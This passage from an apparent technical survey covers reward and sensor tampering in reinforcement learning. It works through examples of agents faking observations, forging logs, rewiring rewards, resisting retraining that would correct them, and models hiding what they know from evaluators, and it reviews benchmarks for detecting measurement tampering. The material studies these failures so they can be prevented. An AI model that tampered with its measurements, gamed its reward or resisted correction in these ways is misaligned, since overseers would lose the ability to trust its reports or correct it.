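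In the tomato garden, the expected reward is easy to calculate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives each wet plant a 3% chance of drying at each step, so a plant that was wet k steps ago and hasn't been watered since is still wet with probability 0.97ᵏ. While the agent is off the bucket, its view is accurate, and the reward function gives the full amount for each plant that looks wet. While the agent is on the bucket, its view carries no information about the plants, so the reward function gives 0.97ᵏ of the full amount per plant, where k is the number of steps since the agent last watered the plant or saw it wet in an accurate view. That fraction is 0.74 after 10 steps and 0.54 after 20. A plant that looked dry in the last accurate view adds no reward until the agent waters it.

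This removes most of the benefit of going to the bucket. With a reward of 0.02 per wet plant per step and eight plants wet at the start, an agent that goes to the bucket and stays there for the rest of a 100-step episode earns about 5, while one that walks the 18-step circuit around the plants earns about 19. A reward based on the latest observation would have given the agent at the bucket more than 50, because in DeepMind's code the bucket makes all 28 floor cells, not just the 13 plants, look like watered tomatoes. That is worth 0.56 per step.

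The agent also has no reason to stay under the bucket just to avoid seeing dry plants. When a plant's reward has fallen to 0.74, an unobstructed look has a 0.74 probability of showing that the plant is wet, which raises the reward to 1, and a 0.26 probability of showing that it is dry, which cuts the reward to 0. The expected reward is still 0.74, and the agent learns which plants need water.

### Why the record must include the actions

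A view full of wet tomatoes could be genuine. In the garden, the reward function can calculate the agent's position from its starting cell and moves, so it can discount the view from the bucket. Without the moves, it would have to rely on an estimate of how often such views are false.

Suppose an agent faces a state that is good with probability 0.3. It can leave the sensor alone and get an accurate reading, or tamper with it to force a good reading without changing the state. The intended reward is 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, so it averages 0.3 under both policies.

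Suppose an evaluator sees only the readings and assumes that the agent tampers 10% of the time. The probability of a good reading is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. A good state always produces a good reading, so Bayes' rule gives

Pr(good state | good reading) = 0.3 / 0.37 = 0.81.

The evaluator gives a reward of 0.81 for a good reading and 0 for a bad one. An agent that always tampers receives 0.81, while an honest agent receives it 30% of the time, for an average of 0.24. If the agent tampered one time in ten, the average reward would be 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.30, the correct average. But the agent chooses how often to tamper, and it receives more reward if it always does.

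Assuming a higher rate of tampering does not help the evaluator. At any assumed rate, a good reading has some positive value, and the tamperer gets that value every time while the honest agent gets it only 30% of the time. An evaluator who also sees the actions can reward the two cases differently. A good reading after tampering gives no information about the true state, so it earns 0.3, while an honest good reading earns 1.

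| What the evaluator sees and assumes | Always tampers | Always honest |
|---|---|---|
| Readings only, 10% tampering | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Readings only, constant tampering | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Readings and actions | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) shows when the actions in a history are redundant. If the policy is fixed and known, each history allows only one action, so the observations alone determine what the agent did. This doesn't hold for an agent in training, which has no fixed policy, or for a tampering agent, which has departed from the policy the designer assumed.

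The record also has to cover everything the agent does. Everitt and Hutter ask why a clever agent would not create extra channels for observing and acting, then use them to stage scenes in front of the original sensor. Their answer is action-observation grounding, which means the agent searches over policies that take its original observations as input and produce its original actions as output, so it never considers a plan that uses another channel.

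This holds by definition for their ideal agents, but they leave open how to ensure it in a practical system. For a history-based reward, grounding keeps the agent's actions in the recorded history, but it does not stop the agent from using its ordinary actions to tamper with its ordinary sensor. In the example above, if the agent tampered through an unrecorded channel and the evaluator assumed every unrecorded step was honest, each forced reading would earn a reward of 1.

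### When the model is wrong

The evaluator who sees the actions must also know what they do. Suppose tampering always works, but the evaluator believes that it works with probability w and otherwise leaves an accurate reading. The payment for a good reading after tampering is then

0.3 / (w + 0.3(1 − w)).

| Believed success rate of tampering | Payment for tampering | Average payment for honesty |
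|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A small error creates only a small incentive to tamper, which even a modest penalty for tampering would outweigh. But an agent that maximises reward looks for the action the model overrates most, so the average error over ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to how much the agent can gain.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a simulated sensor fault that a designer could easily leave out of a model. When a moving agent's contact force exceeds 400 and its forward speed exceeds 3.5, the fault adds ten times the contact force to its reward. An agent trained with this bonus did worse on the real task than an agent that never received it. A reward function that used the whole history would still have added the bonus unless its model included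 the fault.

Abel and colleagues prove a related result about designers who are unsure which environment the agent will face. A task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single Markovian reward expresses it in all of them. A history-based reward can do better if the history reveals which environment the agent is in, but until then it must rely on the designer's prior probabilities.

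### When the agent sees more than the reward function

The policy terms in the proof don't cancel if the agent's policy uses information missing from the record. The agent's choices then depend on the hidden state, so the terms differ between possible states.

Return to the evaluator who sees readings and actions and has a correct model of the sensor. Suppose the agent can see the true state privately and tampers only when it is bad. In the 30% of cases where the state is good, the agent leaves the sensor alone and earns 1. In the other 70% it tampers and earns 0.3, because the evaluator assumes that tampered cases are no worse than average. The agent's average reward is

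0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51,

although the intended reward is still 0.3. The evaluator could correct this by working out that the agent tampers only in bad states, but that would require knowing its policy. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) finds the same dependence in games where players hold private information: the beliefs that follow from the shared record depend on the decision rules the players have used.

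An agent that knows something the designer doesn't can also have a reason to withhold evidence. Suppose the designer of the tomato garden thinks there is an 80% chance that the bucket's cell is a sprinkler that waters every plant. Standing there then gives at least 0.8 of the full reward per plant, whereas the 18-step circuit keeps each plant wet only about 76% of the time. An agent that shared the designer's beliefs would benefit from stepping off and checking the plants, but one that already knew about the bucket would stay put, because a clear view of dry plants would end the reward.

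One remedy is to give zero reward for any reading that follows tampering. The agent with private observations would then receive 0.3, the same as an honest agent. The rule gives too little reward to an agent that disturbs its sensor by accident, and it requires the designer to specify which actions count as tampering. It also works only if the record includes those actions, which it often doesn't when the evaluator is a person who sees only part of a log.

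### Too many histories for a table

The number of possible histories grows quickly. *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that each step multiplies it by the number of actions times the number of observations. An agent with four actions and a view of four tiles, each of which either shows a diamond or doesn't, has 16 possible observations. After ten steps there are

(4 × 16)¹⁰ = 64¹⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

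possible histories. No designer could assign a reward to each one, and no agent could learn them one at a time. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason for studying Markovian rewards in the first place.

Most tasks depend on only a few facts about the history, and a reward machine can store them in its internal state. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a definition in which the machine may also have an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure.

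A machine that computes the reward for "up, right, stop" needs only four states: nothing done yet, gone up, in position, and failed. Any wrong action sends it permanently to the failed state, where the reward is zero. These four states replace a table of 10¹⁸ entries, but such a small machine is possible only when the policy is simple.

According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express any history-based reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition, such as "the depot, then anything, then the office". The tomato reward does not meet this condition in a task without end, because 0.97ᵏ takes a different value for every k. It meets the condition in a 100-step episode, but a single machine that tracked all 13 plants could need 101¹³ internal states,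 or about 10²⁶. It is far simpler to keep one number per plant and multiply it by 0.97 at each step without a clean view.

Designers can sometimes infer a reward machine instead of writing it by hand. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents a method for doing this in partially observed environments. In one example, an agent earns reward for sitting on a sofa only after visiting the toilet. The inferred machine describes the reward in the environment, so if that reward can be tampered with, an accurate machine will reproduce the fault.

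A reward machine also needs information about which events have occurred. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) considers cases where this information is uncertain. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles the uncertainty by keeping a probability for each internal state of the machine and giving the expected reward. If the evidence gives a probability of 0.8 that a robot has picked up the coffee, the robot receives a reward of 0.8 for arriving at the office. This is a compact form of the expected intended reward, and it likewise depends on a correct model of errors. If the robot could trigger the coffee detector at will, a good detector would become unreliable, and the reward would be too high until someone revised the machine's probabilities.

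### Records that someone can rewrite

In the cases so far, the record of the agent's history has been accurate, even when the observations in it were misleading. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent whose memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change that memory. They ask whether the agent could detect a forged history if it had unlimited computing power.

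An agent can sometimes detect a forged history, because a record containing an action that its policy would not have chosen must be false. But Orseau and Ring also describe a forgery that always passes this check. The environment lets the agent act for a number of steps, deletes the second half of them from its memory, changes the last remaining observation, and lets the agent continue from there. The agent did choose every action left in the record. The environment can repeat this indefinitely, so the number of forgeries grows in proportion to time.

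A trustworthy clock would expose this trick because the record would be too short, but it would not catch every forgery. Once a reward-seeking agent stops exploring, its actions can become predictable, and the environment can then prepare two false histories of the right length and switch between them. Orseau and Ring argue that a knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive because its actions remain unpredictable, though they note a gap in their argument.

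The problem is worse for a history-based reward function, because the agent itself may be the forger. An agent that can edit the log can collect fake diamonds and write "up, right, stop" in the log. The forged log has the right length and contains exactly the actions that the reward function checks for. This is still input tampering by the definition used so far, but the agent tampers with the log instead of the camera. A log may be easier to protect, because a designer can keep it on a separate computer, while a camera has to be where the agent works.

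Erasing the agent's memory can also undermine Claim 7 by leaving no deterministic policy that does the task. Orseau and Ring construct a world that resets the agent's memory to the same content and, from the third step onwards, rewards only actions that differ from the one the agent took on the second step. A deterministic agent with the same memory always takes the same action, so it never gets the reward. If there are two actions, an agent that picks at random gets the reward half the time.

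### Memory in the policy and memory in the reward

A better memory can help an agent when someone else falsifies its observations, but it is no substitute for a history-based reward. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies a game in which an adversary chooses what the agent observes and gains whatever the agent loses. An agent that remembers past observations can detect patterns in the adversary's choices and may earn more than any agent without memory. The agent in that game benefits from accurate information. If an agent instead gains from false observations, a good memory may only help it produce them.

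*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (July 2025) shows formally that an optimal agent takes the REWIRE action at every belief state. An appendix extends this result to histories, noting that every inequality still holds if "history" replaces "belief". The constant reward after REWIRE is more than twice as high as any genuine reward. If genuine rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 10 and REWIRE is worth more than 20, however much the agent remembers.

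REWIRE also defeats a history-based reward function, because it is a form of reward-function tampering. The history may show when the agent took the action, but the function that would have withheld the reward is no longer in use. Everitt and colleagues say that history-based rewards do not solve reward-function tampering in general. They propose combining them with methods designed for that problem, such as having the agent evaluate imagined futures with its present reward function. If that function is history-based, the agent gains nothing by installing a new one, and the imagined history still includes any steps the agent takes to falsify its observations.

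## Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs

A reward function that rewards what the history makes probable needs a model of the world that covers the sensor and every way of tampering with it. Such a model is hard for a designer to write, but an agent that plans ahead has to learn one anyway to predict the results of its actions. A belief-based reward uses this learned model. The agent infers what is probably true, and the reward function scores that belief instead of the observation.

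Computing rewards from the agent's beliefs can prevent some tampering that history-based rewards allow. In the earlier sensor example, an agent that could privately see the true state earned an average of 0.51 instead of the intended 0.3, because it knew more than the evaluator. A reward computed from the agent's beliefs would be 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, whatever reading the agent forced, so the average would be 0.3.

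### Utility from a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing rewards from the agent's beliefs as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The idea came from thinking about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. Watching a film doesn't change his view of the real world, because he knows the film is make-believe.

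The agent first infers a model from its history h of actions and observations. Each candidate model q is a program that may use chance, with a prior probability ρ(q) that is lower for longer programs. The agent chooses the program that best explains its history:

λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q).

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. The probability that the program would produce this sequence is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. For a program that outputs 1 and 0 with equal probability, it is 0.125. These values are so close that after three observations the agent would prefer whichever program was shorter.

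The chosen program, q₀, has internal states that stand for hidden facts about the world. Let z be one possible sequence of those states. Hibbard's equation 4 defines the utility of a history as

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z).

Each possible sequence of hidden events has a utility, and the agent averages these utilities, weighting each by the sequence's probability given the agent's history. This average has the same form as the expected intended reward, except that the agent has learned the model instead of receiving it from the designer. The agent also uses only the most probable model, so the average doesn't account for the chance that another model is right.

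The history must include the agent's actions, because without them the agent could not learn that some actions only change what it sees.

### A hidden switch and a delusion box

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a switch. Every fourth step, the environment randomly sets the switch to on or off with equal probability, and the switch doesn't change in between. At each step, the agent guesses the switch's next position, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent normally observes the switch, but it can turn on a delusion box and choose what to observe instead.

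During a training period, the agent learns that whenever the observed value changes, the new value lasts at least four steps. If the agent uses the box for a step or two just after a change, the value it saw before using the box returns once the box is off. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the switch. The designer defined the utility in terms of "the environment variable that is observed", and this description matches the switch in the model, not the observation itself.

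With the box off, the agent predicts three steps out of four with certainty and has to guess on the fourth, so its average utility is

(3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

If the agent leaves the box on, it can't see the results of the resets. From the next reset onwards its guesses are right only half the time, so its average utility falls to 0.5. If the utility instead compared the guess with the next observation, the agent could guess anything, program the box to show the same thing, and be scored as right every time.

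| What the guess must match | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The next observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore doesn't stay in the box permanently, because it needs information about the switch to guess well. But it only needs to look once, just after each reset, and would lose nothing by using the box on the other three steps. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so his argument gives it no reason to avoid the box. In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so real agents will always have something to gain by looking.

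In his other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes directly. The environment has two other variables, which the agent can see. The variables follow a repeating pattern, which breaks with a probability of 1% at each step. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box. He estimates that it would match the variable 99% of the time if it looked at the other two, and half the time if it stayed in the box.

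According to his equations, an agent that looks could be right every time, because the third variable copies a visible one one step later. An agent in the box loses track slowly and would still be right about 96% of the time after seven steps and 72% after seventy. But the box offers no gain in return, so even a small loss is enough to keep the agent out of it.

### Specifying a utility before there is a model

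Hibbard gives examples of agents that avoid self-delusion, but acknowledges that he does not prove this for any broad class of agents. He also notes that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. This is easy for chess, because the designer can supply a complete model, but for the physical world the designer has to describe something and rely on the agent to find it in its model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot define a model-based utility.

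The description may match nothing in the learned model, or it may match several things. The agent then fails or keeps searching. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists but does not discuss how it would work. In his examples the matching is trivial because each environment has only three variables.

The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013) replies in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that inaccurate models also cause much simpler serious failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. That is true, but an agent that maximises utility does not just encounter its model's errors by chance, because it seeks out the plans that the model overrates. If its model does not distinguish a photograph of a diamond from a diamond, the agent will rate taping a photograph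 to the lens as an excellent plan.

### A utility that ignores the sensor

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general version of Hibbard's argument. They consider an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They divide the resulting state into an inner state š, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion d, which describes what the agent's sensor does to the reward signal. If B(š, d | a) is the agent's probability for each state after action a, the value of the action is

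V(a) = Σ B(š, d | a) · u(š, d).

Suppose that u depends only on š. Adding up the probabilities over all values of d gives

V(a) = Σ B(š | a) · u(š),

and the delusion has disappeared. Changing the sensor can't raise this value unless it also changes the inner state.

Defining utility on states does not by itself prevent tampering, because the state includes the condition of the sensor. The ordinary reward utility, d(u′(š)), computes the reward for the inner state and then applies the sensor's effect on it. This utility is highest when the sensor always reports the maximum, so maximizing it favors self-delusion.

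Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries and loses the rest.

| Plan | Inner-state utility | Reward utility |
|---|---|---|
| Play to win, leave the sensor alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Play to win, fix the sensor at 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lose on purpose, fix the sensor at 1 | −1 | 1 |

With the inner-state utility, the agent plays to win but is indifferent between the plans in the first two rows. The theorem shows that the agent has no motive to tamper, but not that it has a motive to avoid tampering. Here the agent takes only one action, so it has no later decision that would require a working sensor. In Hibbard's switch example, the agent needs a working sensor for its later guesses.

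This may be part of why Hibbard disagrees with Everitt and Hutter's reading. In a footnote, they report that he considers his model-based utilities "different in spirit" from their inner-state utilities. They don't give his reasons, but they answer that a similar argument seems to work for both.

They also prove a version for utilities that depend slightly on the sensor. If a delusion can change the utility of any inner state by at most ε, an agent can gain at most ε by adding that delusion to a plan. A designer therefore doesn't have to remove the utility's dependence on the sensor completely.

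Writing u at all is the harder problem, especially for an agent whose internal representation is a neural network its designers can't interpret. Everitt and Hutter would rather have the agent learn u from its rewards, but this gives it another way to tamper. Suppose the chess agent considers two utility functions. The first, with probability 2/3, values a loss at −1, and the second, with probability 1/3, values it at 1. Both value a neutral outcome at 0. The agent can make its goal easier by choosing its evidence. If it loses and fixes its sensor at 1, the false reading rules out the first function, leaving the second, which values the loss at 1.

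Their remedy compares two of the agent's own predictions. One is the probability of each reward that its sensor will report. The other is the probability of each reward according to the utility functions it considers possible. The agent may take an action only if the two agree. After a loss, the candidate functions give a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3, but a fixed sensor would report it with certainty, so the agent may not fix its sensor that way. Among the actions that remain, a loss is worth

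2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

and the agent prefers the neutral outcome, worth 0.

The designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, every state the restricted agent was permitted to choose had an accurate sensor. However, the method assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and ensuring this is an open problem. The candidates may also include the reward utility, which fits every reading, true or false. If the agent gives this utility much weight, the incentive to tamper can return.

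### When the model changes its code

An agent usually keeps learning after its designer has written its utility function. In 2012, Hibbard proved that, under some standard assumptions, an agent will not choose to change its utility function. This is reassuring if the function is right, but a function computed from an early model is only an approximation. In his 2015 book, Hibbard therefore has the agent update the function as its model improves. He warns that the agent may try to stop these updates, since they would lower its utility as measured by its current function.

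Everitt and colleagues analyse a related problem for belief-based rewards, which they write as

Rₜ = R(Bₜ; Θᴿ),

where Bₜ is the agent's belief state and Θᴿ specifies the reward function. The belief state comes from a predictive model, and different models can express the same belief in different ways. A 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 might be (0.9, 0.1) in one model and (0.1, 0.9) in the next. A fixed reward function would treat these as opposite beliefs. Such a change could result from tampering or just from further training.

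Suppose a delivery robot's daily reward is the first of the two numbers, which is initially its probability that the parcel has arrived. When the robot works as intended, it ends the day with the belief (0.9, 0.1) and receives a reward of 0.9. After two days, engineers retrain the model, and the new version reverses the order of the numbers, so the first is now the probability that the parcel has *not* arrived. The robot can keep receiving 0.9 a day only by making sure that the parcel doesn't arrive.

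The robot's preferred behaviour has reversed although nothing in its environment has changed. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. An agent can respond to it in two ways when it plans.

A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later actions will follow the new model. By the present code, each day on which the robot avoids delivering is worth only 0.1. Over ten days, retraining reduces the total from 10 × 0.9 = 9 to

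2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.6,

so the robot would give up as much as 6.4 in reward to prevent it. According to Claim 8, such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It could also keep its objective intact by allowing the retraining and changing the reward function to match.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions. The robot expects a total of 9 whether or not the engineers retrain it, so it has no reason to interfere. Claim 9 states that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. In the causal influence diagram for its plan, no path leads from its action through a later model to a reward that it counts now.

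But Claim 9 concerns only what the agent tries to influence. The TI-ignoring robot still turns against deliveries on the third day, so the engineers have to adjust the reward function whenever they retrain the model. A TI-considering robot would protect itself against an accidental change, but it might also resist a correction its designers wanted to make.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that the model and its belief states affect the environment only through the agent's actions. A warning light that showed the agent's confidence in its success would break the privacy assumption. If people stopped the robot whenever the light showed low confidence, the robot could gain by changing its beliefs, and the diagram would need an arrow from the belief state to the environment. Designers who want to supervise an agent by inspecting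 its beliefs may therefore have to give up the guarantee in Claim 9.

### What the beliefs must contain

If an agent does not tamper with its model, the designer has a stable encoding of its beliefs to interpret, but the agent may still exploit the reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, the agent may earn reward by entering belief states that the reward function wrongly treats as evidence of completion.

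The belief state also has to contain the relevant facts. A model that learns only to predict observations need not represent a fact that will never affect them. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent starts with a clear view, and trying to add a fifth fake picture clears the view again. To predict what the agent would see then, the model has to keep track of the real diamond while the fake ones hide it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that suitable belief-based rewards exist for this world. If the pictures were permanent, an agent with all four tiles covered would see four diamonds forever, and its model could predict every observation without representing the real diamond.

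The reward function can give the agent an incentive to find out more, for instance by giving reward only when the agent's beliefs show clearly that the task is complete. This works only if some course of action would reveal whether the task is complete. A belief state is a function of the history, Bₜ = f(hₜ), so it can't contain information that the history lacks.

For the same reason, a history-based reward can express every task that a belief-based one can. To match R(Bₜ), it can compute f(hₜ) and then apply R. The reverse is not true, because different histories can lead to the same belief. In the tiger problem, a growl from the left followed by one from the right returns the belief to 0.5, where it started, so a reward for listening exactly twice can be computed from the history but not from the belief.

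The reward function often doesn't need the information that the belief state leaves out. Ten growls can come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 orders but lead to only 11 beliefs, because only the difference between the number of growls from each side matters. The belief state also contains everything the agent uses to plan, including what it has learned about its sensors. A reward function could therefore be easier to write or train for belief states than for full histories, provided that the belief states are intelligible. Everitt and colleagues leave the comparison to future experiments and suggest that the best reward functions may use both belief states and histories.

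### Finding out what a network knows

In the tiger problem, the designer knows what each number in the belief state means, but a neural network's internal state may consist of thousands of numbers that nobody has labelled. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem of getting such a network to report the information in its internal state, with sensor tampering as their main example. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The images then show nothing wrong, but the model may still represent the tampering internally because this helps it predict the images.

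Christiano and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to train the system to answer questions whose answers people already know and then ask it about the rest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this training could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents internally, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence available. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but differ when camera footage has misled people.

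For example, suppose people label 1,000 scenes according to whether the real diamond is in the goal area. If the camera was clear in every scene, a direct translator and a human simulator could both match all 1,000 labels. If fake pictures misled the people in 20 scenes, the translator would match only 980 labels, while the simulator would still match all 1,000. Training would then favour the simulator.

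Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to prove general versions of both cases. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it believes is most probable, and robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its training objective no matter how the environment's probabilities change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

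Friedl and colleagues' second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may still produce the simulator. The theorem does not show that it will, and it does not rule out that a strategy that also examines the agent's internal workings could avoid the simulator. They offer no solution but suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

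Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, considers the lack of such a shared division the core of the problem and describes the task as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Hibbard's agent faced the same task when it had to find John Smith's health in a model it had built itself. Friedl and colleagues' theorems show that honest reporting is hard to guarantee even with such a mapping.

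Experiments since 2025 have had some success with easier versions of the problem. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, which requires no access to the model's internal state.

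*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a model's internal states to measure which of several possible answers to a question the model recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method identified the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 by chance. The recognition signal stayed strong when a model hid an answer it knew. When researchers removed the knowledge from the model, the signal fell to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer.

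These results make it more plausible that a reward function could use a network's beliefs, but a probe faces an easier test in an audit than in training. A probe with an accuracy of 0.87 can be useful to an auditor who asks a fixed set of questions. If the same probe determined the reward, training would reinforce any behaviour that led to internal states the probe misread in the agent's favour. The auditor also has to supply the candidate answers, which is difficult when the agent has tampered in a way nobody anticipated.

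## Several sensors faked at once: detecting tampering from the record

A reward function that uses the whole record, or the agent's beliefs, still has to distinguish real success from faked success. Designers can seldom train it on labelled fakes, because a fake that registers as a success on every sensor usually fools the designer too. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether a classifier can learn the difference without such labels. They use "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI system interferes with several measurements at once, and the measurements are reliable enough that they would not all fail together by chance.

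### One diamond and three measurements

In one of their four datasets, each item is a short Python program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, which has a shine and a hardness of 5. A "protector" and then a "robber" run some code. Three measurements then check whether the greatest shine in the vault is 5, whether the greatest hardness is 5, and whether the vault's contents, converted to text, include the word "Diamond". The outcome is good if the diamond is still in the vault.

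Suppose the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, and the robber takes the last item. The robber gets the glass, the diamond stays, and all three measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues call this a real positive.

In another item, the robber runs the same line of code, but the protector has put a rock at the front of the list instead. The diamond is now the last item, so the robber takes it and leaves the rock. The measurements are still all positive:

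| Measurement | Why it is positive |
|---|---|
| Greatest shine is 5 | The protector replaced the shine function with one that always returns 5 |
| Greatest hardness is 5 | The rock is as hard as a diamond |
| Text includes "Diamond" | The protector replaced the text function with one that always returns "[Diamond()]" |

The second item is a fake positive. A reward for three positive measurements would be 1 for both items. But the code determines where the diamond ends up, so the expected intended reward given the full record is 1 for the first item and 0 for the second. A suitable history-based reward therefore exists, and the remaining problem is finding it.

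The designer has two sets of examples. The trusted set contains 5,000 items simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the outcome. The untrusted set contains 20,000 items, some of them more complicated, and people don't know which of its measurements are false. A similar split could arise when an AI system first imitates human demonstrations, which people understand, and then learns by reinforcement to act in ways they don't.

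Researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements from the code, then try to turn it into a classifier for whether the diamond is there. The trusted set can't distinguish the rule "the diamond is there" from the rule "all three measurements are positive", as with the direct translator and the human simulator. Training on the untrusted set, which has 2,000 fake positives, favours the second rule.

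Roger and colleagues score a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. To get an upper bound on the score, they train a classifier on the true outcomes, which a designer would not have in practice.

### Three less tidy datasets

The last column below gives the share of fakes among the untrusted training examples whose measurements are all positive.

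| Dataset | Measurements | How a fake arises | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and text | Code removes the diamond and imitates its properties | 20% |
| Generated stories | An auditor checks a bank's website, calls the bank and examines transactions | An AI forges the evidence that it met a profit target | 45% |
| Text properties | A rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Unrelated rewriting rules add similar features | 9% |
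| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests | A wrong function passes every test | 11% |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be in the account. The trusted stories use very simple English. Roger and colleagues included plans that earn real money through hacking or forgery, so that a classifier could not succeed by spotting suspicious words. In other stories, outsiders tamper with the audit to make the AI look unsuccessful.

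The text-properties task is more contrived. Each item contains a text and a list of conditions that trigger changes to it, and the classifier must decide whether the last condition holds. In one fake positive, the text is a patent for an engine part, and the last condition is that it contains an example, which it doesn't. But its technical tone triggers "hopeful and happy anticipation", its scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers a reference to an action film, so all three measurements are positive.

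In the last dataset, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The test results are accurate, so this is closer to gaming an incomplete reward than to input tampering.

### Looking for fakes without labelled fakes

One baseline trains a model on the trusted set alone to predict whether all the measurements are positive. It works if the model happens to learn the real outcome. Another trains a model to predict the measurements on both sets, and works if the model is less confident about fakes.

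The remaining methods start from the second baseline's model. Most of them add a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. The simplest version trains the probe on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the protector in the example had forgotten to replace the text function, the text would have shown only a rock, so the first two measurements would have been positive and the third negative. Roger and colleagues label such cases as tampering and the trusted cases as free of it, then train a probe to separate the two. They hope that successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model.

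*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. Most of the untrusted positives in the vault dataset are real successes, so the method depends on fakes being more unusual than real successes that people don't understand.

*Probing after concept erasure* (PACE) first finds the difference in the model's average internal state between untrusted cases where all measurements are positive and the rest. It removes this difference, because real and fake positives have the same measurements, and then trains a probe on the trusted set.

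*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model. The model learns to predict each measurement from all the examples, but it learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive without using the untrusted positives. Ideally, it then bases this second prediction on whether the diamond is present and never learns that three separate fakes also produce three positive measurements.

### Scores, and where the methods fail

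These scores come from models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

| Dataset | Methods that did best | Comparison with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Evidence probe 0.93, dirtiness probe 0.91, exclusion fine-tuning 0.89 | Reports differ |
| Generated stories | Evidence probe, followed by the dirtiness probe and PACE | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
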